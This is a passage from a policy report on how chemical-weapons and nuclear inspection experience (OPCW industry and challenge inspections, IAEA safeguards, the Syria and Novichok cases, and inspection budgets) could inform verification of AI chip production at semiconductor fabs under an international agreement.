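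For chips, the most important assumption is that the violation lasts. Making and stockpiling nerve agent for an army might take years, but in the earlier example, a fab that hid 1% of its output needed nearly three months to collect 32,000 processors. In that time, an inspectorate making 200 visits a year would reach an eighth of 400 fabs. If inspectors had a 50% chance of detecting the diversion on each visit, they would have about a 6% chance of catching it before it was complete. They could still find traces in the records later, but the chips would be gone by then.

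The combined system described earlier deals with this by dividing its visits unevenly. Its 30 most advanced fabs would each get a visit every three months. With d at 50%, inspectors would have a 50% chance of catching a three-month diversion while it was happening or just as it ended, and about a 94% chance of catching one that continued for a year. The other 300 fabs would share 30 visits a year, so each would have a 10% chance of a visit in any year and a 23% chance of detection over five years. That chance of detection is low, but about three times as high as at the average OCPF.

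## What a short visit can establish at a chemical plant and at a fab

The chance of catching a cheat depends partly on how often inspectors visit and on d, the chance that a visit to a cheating site exposes the violation. The OPCW doesn't appear to have published a measured value of d for its industry inspections, but its inspectors' aims, instruments and findings suggest that d varies a great deal with the type of violation. At a fab, d would probably be close to 100% for a missing scanner and much lower for a few hundred extra wafers.

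### What the inspectors look for

The treaty's Verification Annex sets different aims for each class of site. At a Schedule 1 facility, inspectors check that the operator has declared the right quantities. At a country's main small-scale facility, they also check that the total stays within the one-tonne limit. At a Schedule 2 site, they have three particular aims: to confirm that the site has no undeclared Schedule 1 chemicals, that the amounts of Schedule 2 chemicals match the declaration, and that nobody is diverting those chemicals to weapons. At Schedule 3 sites and other chemical production facilities (OCPFs), they check that activities are consistent with the declaration, but their only particular aim is to verify that Schedule 1 chemicals are absent and, especially, that none are being produced.

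An inspector at a urea plant is therefore there to make sure that nobody is making nerve agent, not to limit how much urea the plant makes. The tonnage matters mainly because it determines whether the plant belongs on the list.

Inspectors mostly judge this from what they see and read. The UK government advises Schedule 2 companies to expect inspectors to take an interest in special safety features, such as detectors and air filters, in their laboratories, workshops and warehouses. An ink maker has little use for equipment that protects staff from nerve agent, so inspectors who found some would have reason to ask why it was there.

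Under the OPCW's guidelines for Schedule 2 sites, inspectors use monthly and yearly summaries to check whether activity matches the declaration. They use batch records, daily inventories and live data on the plant's screens to judge whether those summaries are reliable. The plant's own analyses of its waste and emissions help them rule out undeclared scheduled chemicals. Inspectors examine Schedule 1 facilities more closely. In the OPCW's (2016) report template for these facilities, they list each room with its main equipment and activity, then take an inventory of the Schedule 1 chemicals.

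### Sampling and analysis

Inspectors can also test for scheduled chemicals, but they seldom do. They used sampling and analysis in six of the 200 industry inspections in 2024, according to the OPCW. The annual number had fallen from 11 in 2015 to six in 2019, although total inspections stayed at 241 a year. Inspectors then took samples in just two inspections in the four years from 2020 to 2023. From 2015 to 2024, they did so in 55 of 1,923 inspections, or just under 3%.

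Most sampling takes place at Schedule 2 sites, but inspections of OCPFs sometimes include it. One inspection of a British OCPF in 2024 and one in 2025 included sampling, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* (2026).

The work involved probably explains much of why sampling is rare. It usually adds two inspectors to the team, and they need about 20 square metres of laboratory space and a power supply that may have to stay on overnight. Plant staff take the samples under the plant's own safety rules while the inspectors watch, according to the OPCW's *Chemical Analysis in the Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*.

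The inspectors bring a portable gas chromatograph-mass spectrometer. They use a solvent, such as dichloromethane or water, to extract the chemicals of interest from the sample, and inject a little of the liquid into the instrument. Heat turns it to vapour, and a stream of gas carries the vapour through a long, thin tube. Different chemicals travel at different speeds, so they come out at different times. As each one emerges, the instrument breaks its molecules into charged fragments and records their masses as a pattern, called a mass spectrum, which helps identify the chemical.

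Software on a laptop separates the patterns of chemicals that emerged at almost the same time. The inspectors then look for matches in the OPCW Central Analytical Database, which holds reference data on chemicals relevant to the treaty.

A full analysis of a sample could reveal a company's recipe. The OPCW's *Sampling and Analysis LAB* describes a "restricted" mode that inspectors can use to prevent this. They work without the general libraries that chemists use to identify ordinary compounds, so they can recognise a nerve agent precursor but not a company's new dye. The US government tells American companies that its regulations also limit what inspectors may test for.

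If the result leaves a doubt that nobody can resolve at the plant, the sample can go to at least two OPCW-approved laboratories, which must pass a test every year. For the test, the organisers add several chemicals to a solid or liquid at 1 to 50 parts per million, often with diesel fuel or something else that makes them harder to find. According to *Highlighting the Importance of Authentic Reference Chemicals*, a laboratory must confirm its findings with at least two techniques, and it loses its approval if it wrongly identifies a chemical.

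Chemical analysis can also detect past activity. Nerve agents are so reactive that analysts often find only their breakdown products, but these can show which agent was originally present, according to *Analysis of Organophosphorus-Based Nerve Agent Degradation Products by Gas Chromatography-Mass Spectrometry (GC-MS)*. Some of these products are hard to detect by GC-MS unless the analyst first converts them into other compounds.

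The OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026) reports that a sample taken at an undeclared location in Syria in August 2025, eight months after the government fell, contained a chemical warfare agent and its breakdown products. But detecting a chemical doesn't always resolve an issue. In November 2018 inspectors detected a Schedule 2 chemical at a Syrian government research centre in Barzah, and six years later Syrian officials still had not given the OPCW enough information to close the issue. Both findings came from special missions to Syria, whereas at an ordinary chemical plant inspectors nearly always rely on the tour and the records to conclude that there is no nerve agent.

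### What inspectors have found

The OPCW sorts discrepancies into three grades, according to the UK government's guide for companies. The mildest is a request for further information, usually about something like an out-of-date address or the wrong product code. An "issue requiring further attention" is more serious, such as a plant that the company should have declared but didn't, or a considerably inaccurate production figure. The most serious grade is an "uncertainty", which means inspectors could not balance the quantities or could not see enough of the site to rule out Schedule 1 chemicals.

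| Result of the 200 industry inspections in 2024 | Number |
|---|---|
| Uncertainty | 0 |
| Issue requiring further attention | 11 |
| Recommendation to add information to the declaration | 108 |
| OCPF that declaration errors had wrongly made inspectable | 3 |

These categories may overlap, so inspectors probably found nothing to correct in about 80 to 90 inspections. They therefore found some fault with the declaration in more than half of the inspections, but were always able to confirm compliance. Britain's five inspections in 2025, three of them at OCPFs, also left no unresolved issues.

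The faults partly result from how governments collect the data. The OPCW scientific advisers' *Final Report of SAB TWG on Verification as presented to SAB* found that governments were inconsistent in how they declared plants that make organic chemicals. It suggested that OPCW staff visit National Authorities to review how these offices gather their figures. A chip inspectorate could do the same, since one visit to a national office might correct errors in the declarations of many fabs.

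No routine industry inspection is publicly known to have exposed a chemical weapons programme. When the OPCW reached 3,000 industry inspections, it announced that the inspections had confirmed the sites' activities complied with the treaty, Diplomat Magazine reported. The total has since risen to almost 5,000.

Two members of the treaty are known to have hidden chemical weapons from the OPCW. Libya joined in 2004, and its new government declared a concealed stock of mustard gas shells in 2011, after Muammar Gaddafi's fall. Syria joined in 2013, and its former government continually tried to mislead inspectors about the extent of its programme, according to the OPCW. Industry inspectors uncovered neither case and could hardly have done so, because both governments kept what they were hiding at military and government sites. These cases therefore provide little evidence of how well a visit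 would detect nerve agent production at a declared commercial plant.

### What a clean record shows

We would expect a clean record if every company complied, but also if some cheated and inspectors could not detect it. Simple arithmetic shows how well the record can distinguish between these two cases.

Suppose that a share p of sites is cheating and that each visit to a cheating site has a chance d of exposing it. The chance that N visits expose nobody is:

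(1 − pd)^N

The OPCW had carried out 4,891 industry inspections up to August 2025. With that many inspections, the chance of exposing nobody drops below 5% once p × d exceeds about 0.06%, where p is the share of sites that are cheating and d is the chance that an inspection exposes a cheating site. If d is 50%, probably no more than about 0.12% of sites are cheating. The table applies the same calculation to the 5,072 sites that were inspectable at the end of 2024.

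| Chance that a visit exposes a cheat | Largest plausible share of sites cheating | Number of sites |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.12% | 6 |
| 10% | 0.6% | 31 |
| 1% | 6% | about 310 |

The record is strong evidence that cheating at declared plants is rare if visits detect it reasonably well, but hundreds of sites could be cheating if visits hardly ever detect it. The calculation also favors the OPCW, because it assumes that cheats are no better than other sites at avoiding selection and that the share of cheats has not changed since 1997.

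The errors that inspectors find are some evidence that d is well above zero. An inspector who notices that a company has declared the wrong number of production units is reading the records and looking at the plant. But honest companies don't hide their mistakes, so inspectors will find those more easily than deliberate violations. Hundreds of cheating sites also seem unlikely because a secret shared by so many workforces would probably have leaked.

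The negotiators of a chip agreement could estimate d by asking a few willing fabs to introduce known discrepancies, such as a scanner missing from the list or a false entry in the production records, and sending in inspectors who did not know what to look for. The OPCW already tests its laboratories in much the same way. The result would be an upper estimate, because the trial would not reproduce the ingenuity of a government determined to cheat.

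### Banned chemicals and surplus chips

Sarin is a different substance from urea, so if inspectors find sarin at a fertiliser plant, they don't need to know how much the plant made or who was going to buy it. Their restricted test works for the same reason, as they can search only for a short list of forbidden chemicals.

An AI processor made over quota or meant for a banned buyer may be identical to the one next to it on the wafer. No test of the chip itself could reveal the violation, so inspectors would have to establish how many chips the fab made and where they went.

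The closest match in the chemical regime is the mass balance at Schedule 2 sites. The one-tonne limit on Schedule 1 chemicals is an actual quota, but it applies to quantities small enough to store in one room. Neither has given inspectors much experience of policing a limit on a mass-produced commercial product.

The OPCW's experience of tracking where chemicals go is discouraging. When one country exports a Schedule 2 or Schedule 3 chemical to another, both are supposed to report it, and the OPCW compares the figures. In the declarations for 2023, governments reported 807 transfers above the declaration threshold. The two sides' figures disagreed for 567 of them, or 70%, according to the OPCW. Most of these discrepancies are probably innocent, since a shipment can leave in December and arrive in January, and customs offices classify goods differently. But an inspectorate that finds discrepancies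 in most transfers will struggle to notice the few that matter. Chips are easier to trace because manufacturers can give each one a serial number, whereas one tonne of thiodiglycol looks like any other.

An agreement could make the problem more like the chemical one by banning a type of chip outright, so that inspectors could look for that type. This might still be difficult at a fab, because companies can turn the same piece of silicon into different products. After the United States restricted chip exports in 2022, Nvidia sold China the A800, a version of its A100 with slower connections to other chips. Both used the same chip design, so an inspector examining a wafer could not have told which product it would become.

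Fabs leave traces of what they have made, but these are mostly data. Each product needs its own set of masks, and the fab's computers record each wafer's path through the machines. The company controls that database and could alter it, whereas nerve agent residue stays in a chemical plant's pipes until it degrades or someone cleans it out.

### What inspectors could confirm at a fab

The table below is an estimate of what a team of four could do if the company cooperates and lets the inspectors read its production records on site. Neither Wasil and colleagues nor Scher and colleagues set out these checks step by step, and nobody has published a trial of them at a working fab, so the last column gives the nearest precedent.

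| Check | In one day | In four days | Trade secret at risk | Nearest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanners | Match every declared scanner to its serial number | Search the rest of the building for undeclared ones | The fab's capacity and layout | IAEA counts of sealed fuel assemblies |
| Wafers processed | Compare the declared total with the company's own records | Trace a sample of wafers and compare totals with suppliers' deliveries | Output and the share of chips that work | OPCW records checks at Schedule 2 sites |
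| Type of product | See the size of the chips on a few wafers | Compare a larger sample with the list of masks | Customers' designs | The OPCW's restricted chemical test |
| Destination | Read the list of direct customers | Follow a sample of shipments to the next factory | Customers' names and orders | OPCW checks on diversion and transfers |

#### Scanners

Two pairs of inspectors would need about five hours to check a fab's 60 scanners, at ten minutes per scanner. The serial-number check is the most reliable one available.

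Confirming that the fab has no other scanners is harder. Inspectors would have to look into every room big enough to hold one, much as OPCW inspectors do at a Schedule 1 facility. An EUV scanner is about the size of a bus and needs a cleanroom, which limits where it could be, but a large fab may cover the area of several football pitches. Inspectors would probably need one day to check the rooms where the company says it does its lithography, and four days to check the whole building.

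A competitor could use the number and mix of scanners, but not their serial numbers, to estimate roughly how much the fab can make. The order of the machines could also reveal something about its process. The inspectors could keep to an agreed route and leave the list at the fab.

#### Wafers processed

In one day, inspectors could read the year's total from the company's production system and check that it matches the declaration. This would catch a careless error, but not a company that had entered the same false figure in both places.

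Four days would allow a better test. A fab that processes 20,000 wafers a month handles 240,000 a year, or 9,600 carriers of 25. By tracing 40 carriers a day for three days, the team could follow 120 of them from delivery of the blank wafers to shipment of the finished ones. If 1% of the year's carriers had false records, the team would have about a 70% chance of picking at least one. It would then have to recognise the record as false, and it would miss any wafers the company had never recorded.

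Purchases of blank wafers and counts of scanner printings might reveal unrecorded wafers, but these figures never match a fab's output exactly. Fabs use some wafers to test their machines, and they strip and reprint layers that come out badly. Suppose a fab makes 20,000 wafers a month and each needs 20 layers from the scanners, for a total of 400,000 printings. Reprinting 2% of layers, if that is normal for the fab, adds 8,000 printings. Secretly making 1% more wafers would add only 4,000, which could be hard to distinguish from a month with more reprinting than usual.

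Inspectors who counted every wafer would still be unsure how many working chips a fab made. At sixty large processors per wafer, 20,000 wafers a month hold 1.2 million processors. A change of one percentage point in the share that works therefore changes monthly output by 12,000 processors, as many as the fab could make by hiding 1% of its wafers. Chipmakers guard the share that works closely because it largely determines their costs. Some testing also happens at another factory, where workers cut up the wafers and package the chips, so inspectors would have to visit that factory too for an accurate count.

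#### Type of product

An inspector can catch some false declarations by looking at finished wafers, which reveals almost nothing about the chips' design. The largest AI processors are about 8 square centimetres, so some sixty fit on a wafer, whereas a wafer of phone chips holds several hundred. If a company declared a carrier as phone chips and the wafers inside held sixty chips each, the inspector would know at once that something was wrong.

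Chip size is only a rough guide to whether a chip is an AI processor. Some processors for ordinary servers and network equipment are also very large, and a designer can build an AI processor from several smaller chips. To be more certain, inspectors would need to compare the pattern on the wafer with a reference image.

In principle, a sealed instrument could compare a wafer with a library of known chips and show only whether they matched, as the OPCW's instruments do in restricted mode. But the OPCW can keep reference data on nerve agents without exposing any company's secrets, while a chip library would consist almost entirely of such secrets. It would also need a new entry for every new product. Developing such an instrument could take years. Until then, inspectors on a four-day visit could establish the type of product only by checking wafers against the company's own list of masks and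 products.

#### Destination

A contract chipmaker knows which firm ordered a wafer and where the wafer was sent. Inspectors could read the customer list in a day and, given four days, could compare a sample of invoices with shipping documents. Customer names and order sizes are commercially sensitive because they show which designer is about to launch a product and how many units it expects to sell.

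A fab's customer is usually a chip designer, not the company that will run the chips. A processor may pass through a packaging plant, a server maker and a distributor before it reaches a data centre. A visit to the fab could confirm that 5,000 wafers went to a packaging plant in Malaysia, but the fab would have no record of who eventually bought the chips.

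## Undeclared sites and the unused challenge inspection

All of these checks take place at fabs that a government has declared, so routine inspections cannot catch a secret one. The CWC's remedy for secret chemical plants is the challenge inspection, which *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) calls a "safety net" for undeclared facilities.

### How a challenge inspection works

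The *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding* article of the Chemical Weapons Convention lets any State Party request an inspection of any place that another State Party controls. The request goes to the Director-General and the Executive Council, the OPCW's governing board of 41 countries. It must identify the site, the rule that the other government may have broken and the information behind the suspicion. The treaty encourages but does not require governments to first ask for an explanation, which the other side must give within ten days.

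The accused government has no right to refuse the inspection. It goes ahead unless, within 12 hours, three-quarters of all the Council's members (31 countries) decide that the request was frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty's scope. Neither of the two governments involved may take part in that decision. The Council can later consider whether a government that abused the right to request an inspection should pay some of the cost.

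The table gives the latest time that the Chemical Weapons Convention's rules on *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* allow for each step at an undeclared site.

| Hours from the team's arrival in the country | What the inspected government must have done |
|---|---|
| 12 before | Received the request and the location of the site |
| 12 after | Begun recording the vehicles that leave the site |
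| 24 after | Accepted the boundary in the request or proposed another that includes all of it |
| 36 after | Taken the team to the edge of the site |
| 108 after | Let the team in |

The inspectors then have 84 hours, unless the government agrees to more. Most of the 108 hours, up to three days, is for arguing about the boundary. With the 12 hours' notice, a government could have 120 hours between learning of the inspection and letting the inspectors in, the same notice an ordinary chemical plant gets before a routine visit. Access is faster at declared Schedule 1, 2 and 3 plants, where the team must reach the boundary within 24 hours and the briefing may last no more than three hours.

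Inspectors can start work outside the fence while the argument goes on. In a band up to 50 metres wide, they may take samples of air, soil and waste water and film the exits. They may also check vehicles leaving the site, but not people or their private cars.

Once inspectors are inside, the government can shield secrets under the managed access rules, and in exceptional cases it can admit only individual inspectors to part of a site. It must allow "the greatest degree of access", but it may take account of constitutional limits on searches and may protect national security. It may not use these rights to hide a violation. If it still refuses access, the inspectors cannot force their way in. They report how much access they had, and the Council decides how to interpret that. Britain's trial inspections at government facilities were encouraging. Tucker records that one of the main lessons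 was that no building is too sensitive for some form of access.

### Why nobody has asked for one

The OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (July 2025) confirmed that no State Party had requested a challenge inspection since the treaty took effect in 1997. In March 2026 governments were using Article IX to discuss alleged chemical attacks in Sudan, but the OPCW had still not received a sufficiently substantiated request to do more.

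Tucker wrote in *Verifying the Chemical Weapons Ban*, an early 2007 article, that the United States had publicly accused China, Iran, Russia and Sudan of violating the treaty without requesting a challenge inspection of any of them. He gives several reasons for this reluctance. The accuser may have to reveal secret intelligence, and inspectors may find no proof, particularly if nobody knows exactly where to look. The Council might block the request, and the accused can retaliate by demanding to see a sensitive site in the accuser's country. Because a request is a confrontation, governments often prefer to raise their concerns in private.

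The fear of a false alarm is reasonable. According to Tucker's earlier workshop report, inspectors were unlikely to find anything as clear as filled munitions, though they might find a pattern of discrepancies that strongly suggested a violation. A government that had publicly accused a rival might not think such a pattern was enough.

Challenge inspections also face practical obstacles. The workshop's scenario was an inspection of a 700-acre industrial complex that needed 30 inspectors, but the airlines flying there could take only ten passengers per flight. In practice, by the end of May 2025, 51 States Parties still had not named the airports or other entry points that inspectors should use, and 107 had given the OPCW no information about radio frequencies.

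The first challenge inspection becomes harder to request with each year that passes without one. *The Verification Regime within and outside the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bertha, 2021) argues that expectations for the first inspection, and the attention it would attract, keep growing, so an inconclusive result would do more damage. Governments have instead used other channels, including special OPCW missions in Germany, Iraq, Malaysia, Syria, Ukraine and Britain. Governments can usually arrange these missions with less confrontation because the host has asked for help.

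The treaty does not let the OPCW's staff initiate any investigation themselves, as the Director-General told the Council in October 2025 (OPCW (2025)). They can use public information to help a government find plants it should have declared, but only with that government's consent, according to *Enhancing the Management and Enforcement of Compliance in the CW Regime* (2021) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute.

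A government that has watched its rivals complain for almost thirty years without requesting a challenge inspection has little reason to fear one, although nobody can prove that the right to request one doesn't deter cheating. Tucker suggested that governments start by using challenge inspections for small questions, such as whether a particular plant should have been declared. A chip agreement could go further and give each government a yearly quota of inspections at sites of its choice. A request would then be an ordinary use of the quota, much like inspections under New START, rather than a public accusation.

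### Syria

Syria joined the CWC in 2013, after a sarin attack near Damascus killed hundreds of people and the United States threatened to respond with force. Syria declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, which other countries helped to remove and destroy. That September, the Council also told inspectors to visit any other site that a State Party linked to Syria's chemical weapons programme, unless the Director-General thought the visit unwarranted. Governments could therefore have inspectors sent to undeclared sites in Syria without requesting a challenge inspection.

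Even with this access, the inspectors could not establish what chemical weapons Syria had. Beginning in 2014, OPCW staff identified 26 outstanding issues in Syria's declarations, some involving large quantities of chemical agents and munitions that might be undeclared. Meanwhile, Syrian forces kept using chemical weapons. An OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that the air force had dropped sarin twice and chlorine once on the town of Al-Lataminah in March 2017. In April 2021, member countries suspended Syria's voting rights, the first time they had done this to a member, according to AP (2026).

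Bashar al-Assad's government fell in December 2024, and the new government let inspectors in. In March 2026 the OPCW reported that only seven of the 26 issues were resolved. More than 100 locations may have been connected to the programme, and inspectors had visited 20 of them in the previous year. A speaker at the UN Security Council that month said further visits were on hold because of conflict in the region, according to Rev's transcript, *UN Security Council Meeting on 3/10/26* (2026).

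In May, the OPCW announced the discovery of dozens of undeclared chemical bombs and rockets. Syria amended its declaration on 15 June to add facilities, munitions and storage sites, and the Council restored its voting rights on 9 July. *The Restoration of Syria's Institutional Rights* (Abdulghany, 2026) points out that 19 issues were still open on 29 June, so Syria had not met the original condition for getting its rights back. Governments had created an exception to reward its cooperation. In August, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 chemical munitions, according to the Department for Energy Security & Net Zero's *Statement to the 31st Session of the Conference of the States Parties*.

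Delaying an inspection can allow evidence to disappear even when a government is cooperating. In August 2025, former weapons experts told the OPCW about 75 undeclared cylinders at a military base near Aleppo. The OPCW asked Syria to leave them in place, but the two sides put off the visit because the area was unsafe. When inspectors arrived on 27 January 2026, the cylinders were gone. Syrian officials said that someone had removed them on 24 December and that they had reportedly been destroyed at a scrapyard. Inspectors found parts there that may have come from the cylinders.

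### The Novichok poisonings

In March 2018 someone poisoned Sergei Skripal, a former Russian intelligence officer, and his daughter Yulia in Salisbury, England. The poison was a Novichok, one of a family of nerve agents that Soviet chemists invented. The Skripals survived, but Dawn Sturgess, a local woman, later died after contact with the same agent. In 2020 the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny survived a poisoning with a Novichok. Britain and other Western governments attribute the attacks to the Russian state. Russia denies this, as UNIDIR notes.

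The dispute continued in February 2026, when Britain, France, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden said they had investigated Navalny's 2024 death in a Russian prison and concluded that he had been poisoned with epibatidine, a toxin found in a South American frog.

In September 2017, less than six months before the Salisbury attack, the OPCW confirmed that Russia had destroyed its entire declared chemical weapons stockpile of almost 40,000 tonnes. If Western governments are right about who was responsible, Russia had nerve agent that its declarations did not cover. But the attackers needed very little. According to UNIDIR, the treaty's negotiators were mainly concerned with "militarily significant quantities" and barely discussed assassinations. A small laboratory could produce a few grams of nerve agent, and no realistic number of inspections would find every such laboratory.

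The treaty's schedules made the problem worse by omitting Novichoks until June 2020. The treaty has always banned the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, but the routine declaration rules did not cover Novichoks while they were unlisted. Tucker pointed out this gap in 2007. Russia refused to acknowledge that it had developed Novichoks, and several Western governments feared that listing them would reveal their chemical structure to terrorists.

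### Whether industry inspections failed

Industry inspectors could not have prevented these cases, because the Syrian weapons were at government sites and the agent attributed to Russia, if that attribution is correct, also came from the state. The cases are strong evidence that a government can file a false declaration and keep weapons for years, but they are not evidence that visits to commercial plants are ineffective.

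Inspecting commercial sites such as fertiliser plants is arguably useful even if governments make chemical weapons at secret state sites that inspectors don't visit. The inspections make it riskier to use commercial industry, so a government that wants to cheat has to build and supply its own secret plant, which costs more and gives intelligence agencies more to notice.

How much this helps depends on how hard a secret plant is to hide, and chemical plants are fairly easy to hide. Tucker describes small multipurpose plants that can switch quickly from one product to another, and "microreactors", tiny reaction vessels that could make large volumes in a small space if hundreds ran side by side. Even a private group, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, built a nerve agent plant in a three-storey building at its compound in the early 1990s. The cult killed people with sarin in two cities before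 police raided the compound in March 1995.

### Iraq, the Additional Protocol and Iran

The IAEA had the same weakness before 1991. Its inspectors regularly visited Tuwaitha, a nuclear research centre near Baghdad, and checked the reactor fuel that Iraq had declared. Meanwhile, Iraqi scientists were working on uranium enrichment in other buildings there, and Iraq was building an enrichment plant at Tarmiya, which the IAEA had never visited. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq lost the Gulf War and the UN Security Council gave them far wider powers. Baker writes that Iraq nearly developed nuclear weapons despite inspections.

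The IAEA has a power that resembles the challenge inspection. Its leadership can request a "special inspection" of an undeclared site without waiting for a government to make an accusation. In February 1993 it asked to inspect two sites in North Korea, which refused and announced the next month that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The IAEA has made almost no use of special inspections since, so its experience is no proof that last-resort inspections work.

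The Additional Protocol instead made extra access routine. A country that accepts it must declare much more, including uranium mines, nuclear research that uses no nuclear material, factories that make centrifuge parts, and exports of certain equipment. Inspectors can usually visit with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already at the site and want to see another building. They can also ask to take environmental samples anywhere in the country, though a government that cannot provide access may offer a nearby location or some other way to answer the inspectors' question.

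Baker finds that the political bar to investigating a suspect site is much lower under the Additional Protocol, and that such investigations happen much more often. But inspectors still need to know where to look, and they depend partly on tips from national intelligence agencies. UNIDIR notes that the OPCW has no equivalent of the IAEA's yearly conclusions about whole countries.

Iran shows how easily a government can withdraw this access. An exile group revealed its enrichment site at Natanz in 2002, and the United States, Britain and France exposed another, at Fordow, in 2009. Iran applied the Additional Protocol voluntarily from 2003 to 2006 and again from 2016, but stopped in February 2021. On 12 June 2025 it announced another enrichment site, which inspectors had not seen. Israel attacked the next day, and the IAEA stopped its inspections.

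The IAEA had very good figures for Iran's uranium up to the attack, but by late 2026 it had gone more than a year without verifying the most dangerous part of the stock. Inspectors can use detailed accounts of declared material to work out what could be missing, but not to get into a site that a government has closed.

### Would anyone notice a secret fab?

A full-size fab would be much harder to hide than a chemical plant. The table compares both with a centrifuge plant and a small fab. Its figures are rough estimates, useful only for their order of magnitude.

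| Secret plant | Output | Building | Electricity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nerve agent plant | Tonnes a year | Small factory | Under 1 megawatt |
| Centrifuge plant | Uranium for one bomb a year | Warehouse | Under 1 megawatt |
| Small fab | 1,000 wafers a month | Factory with a large cleanroom | 5 to 20 megawatts |
| Large fab | 20,000 wafers a month | Several football pitches | 100 megawatts or more |

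The estimate for a large fab fits what the industry reports. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's AI chips, reported using roughly 25 billion kilowatt-hours of energy in 2023, nearly all of it electricity. That is an average total power draw of almost 3,000 megawatts, or well over 100 megawatts for each of its fewer than twenty fab sites. Large fabs also take years to build. TSMC began work on its first advanced fab in Arizona in 2021 and started volume production there in late 2024. There would be plenty of time to spot a project of that size in satellite images.

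A small fab is the greater worry. If it processed 1,000 wafers a month, with sixty large processors on each, it would make 60,000 processors a month. Even if half of them failed, the fab could make the 32,000 needed for the forbidden training run in the earlier example in little more than a month. It would use about as much electricity as many ordinary factories. The data centre running those chips would need about 45 megawatts, so it might be easier to find than the fab.

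A government can also hide a building's purpose instead of the building itself. In August 2023 Bloomberg reported that the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, had warned its members that Huawei, the Chinese technology company, was acquiring and building fabs under other companies' names, which could help it get around American export controls. Satellite images could presumably show all of these plants, but they could not show who controlled them.

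Suppliers' records are therefore likely to be a better clue than size or electricity use. Fabs depend on a few suppliers for mask materials and wafers as well as scanners. Two Japanese companies make most of the specially coated glass plates used to make EUV masks, and five companies make most of the world's 300-millimetre blank wafers. A secret fab would need regular deliveries of wafers, chemicals and spare parts for hundreds of machines. Baker lists monitoring purchases among the methods that can reveal undeclared nuclear sites. It should work better for fabs than for chemical weapons, because a nerve agent plant can use ordinary pumps and pipes from many suppliers.

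Suppliers could also help inspectors detect an incomplete first declaration, like Syria's. If a government leaves a scanner off its initial list, later counts against that list will not reveal the omission. No supplier could have provided a record of Syria's sarin, but inspectors could compare a government's list of scanners with ASML's and Nikon's sales records. They might struggle to trace DUV scanners that companies had resold.

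This advantage would disappear in a country that made its own equipment. Reuters reported in December 2025 that Chinese engineers had completed a prototype EUV machine in a high-security laboratory in Shenzhen early that year. The machine had not yet made working chips, but its completion had gone unreported for months. China can already make advanced chips with DUV scanners, some of which it bought years ago. A small fab that used older scanners and Chinese parts would be the hardest kind to find, and one of the most important to find under a US-China agreement.

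Even a small fab needs hundreds of skilled people, which makes a leak more likely. But the Soviet biological weapons programme stayed hidden for years despite its size, so an agreement could not rely on leaks.

If a government found a suspicious building, the chemical treaty's rules for challenge inspections would suit a fab quite well, because the five days they allow before inspectors get inside are too few to remove an EUV scanner. Wafers could be driven past the inspectors at the gate in private cars, but the machines that made them are too large for that. Inspectors could tell whether a room held a scanner even if they were only allowed to look from the doorway.

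Under the CWC, a challenge inspection happens only if one government is willing to accuse another in public. An inspectorate for chips should instead be able to choose some sites itself, as the IAEA does under the Additional Protocol, and should do so every year so that a visit does not imply guilt. It could often base its choice on a delivery record or an electricity bill, in which case no government would have to reveal an intelligence source.

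## Cost, staffing and delivery of each model for several hundred fabs

A chip inspectorate would have to pay for visits to suspicious buildings as well as routine ones. The OPCW's entire budget, which includes industry inspections, is about €83 million a year, less than half the price of one new EUV scanner. An inspectorate of the same size would be cheap by the chip industry's standards, but one that visited every fab each month would need several times what the IAEA spends on safeguards worldwide. A budget also doesn't guarantee that planned visits happen. In two of the past seven years, the OPCW made fewer than a third of its planned visits to ordinary chemical plants, and in November 2026 it ran short of cash.

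### The OPCW's programme and budget

OPCW inspectors carried out 200 industry inspections in 2025, the target governments had set, across 39 States Parties. The OPCW told its Executive Council in March 2026 that they went to 11 Schedule 1 facilities, 49 Schedule 2 sites, 10 Schedule 3 sites and 130 other chemical production facilities (OCPFs). The total was the same as in 2024, but with seven more visits to Schedule 2 sites and seven fewer to OCPFs. Since a Schedule 2 inspection can last four days and an OCPF inspection only one, the 2025 programme probably took slightly more of the inspectors' time.

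Governments approved 210 OPCW inspections for 2026 and 241 for 2027. The same decision set a 2026 budget of €82.9 million (OPCW, 2025), with €33.2 million for verification and €47.5 million for international cooperation, administration and other costs. The remaining €2.2 million goes to two special funds, one for security at headquarters and one for the mission in Syria. The 2027 budget is slightly smaller at €82.0 million, with €34.2 million for verification.

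The decision calls for "an adequate number of inspectors" but doesn't specify a number. The OPCW probably employs about a hundred. Between October 2025 and March 2026, 53 of them took at least one training course, for a total of 984 training days, or an average of nearly 19 days each. These inspectors already knew the job, whereas a new chip inspectorate would have to train everyone from the start.

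### What one visit costs

Dividing the budget by the number of approved inspections gives two very different answers for the cost of a visit.

| Calculation | 2026 (210 inspections) | 2027 (241 inspections) |
|---|---|---|
| Verification chapter per inspection | €158,000 | €142,000 |
| Whole budget per inspection | €395,000 | €340,000 |

Neither figure measures the cost of inspecting commercial plants. The verification chapter also covers work unrelated to them. In the five months before March 2026, inspectors made seven visits in China to check on chemical weapons that Japan abandoned there. They also inspected old weapons in Belgium, France, Germany and the United States, and former weapons factories in Russia and Iraq. But the chapter leaves out most of the overheads that any inspectorate needs, such as buildings, computer security and a finance office. The whole budget includes those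 overheads, but it also covers courses for chemists and first responders and meetings among 193 governments.

From 2026 to 2027, the verification chapter grows by about €963,000 and the number of inspections by 31, which comes to roughly €31,000 for each extra inspection, a fifth of the average. This figure may be a little off in either direction, because salaries rise and other verification work changes from year to year, but a low figure is plausible for an organisation that already has the inspectors, laboratory and equipment. A new organisation would have none of these, so the average is a better guide to what it would pay.

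### Inspection effort at an enrichment plant

The IAEA's standard safeguards agreement limits how much routine inspection a plant must accept. For a plant that handles uranium enriched to no more than 5%, the yearly maximum, in days that one inspector spends at the plant, is:

100 + 0.4 × E

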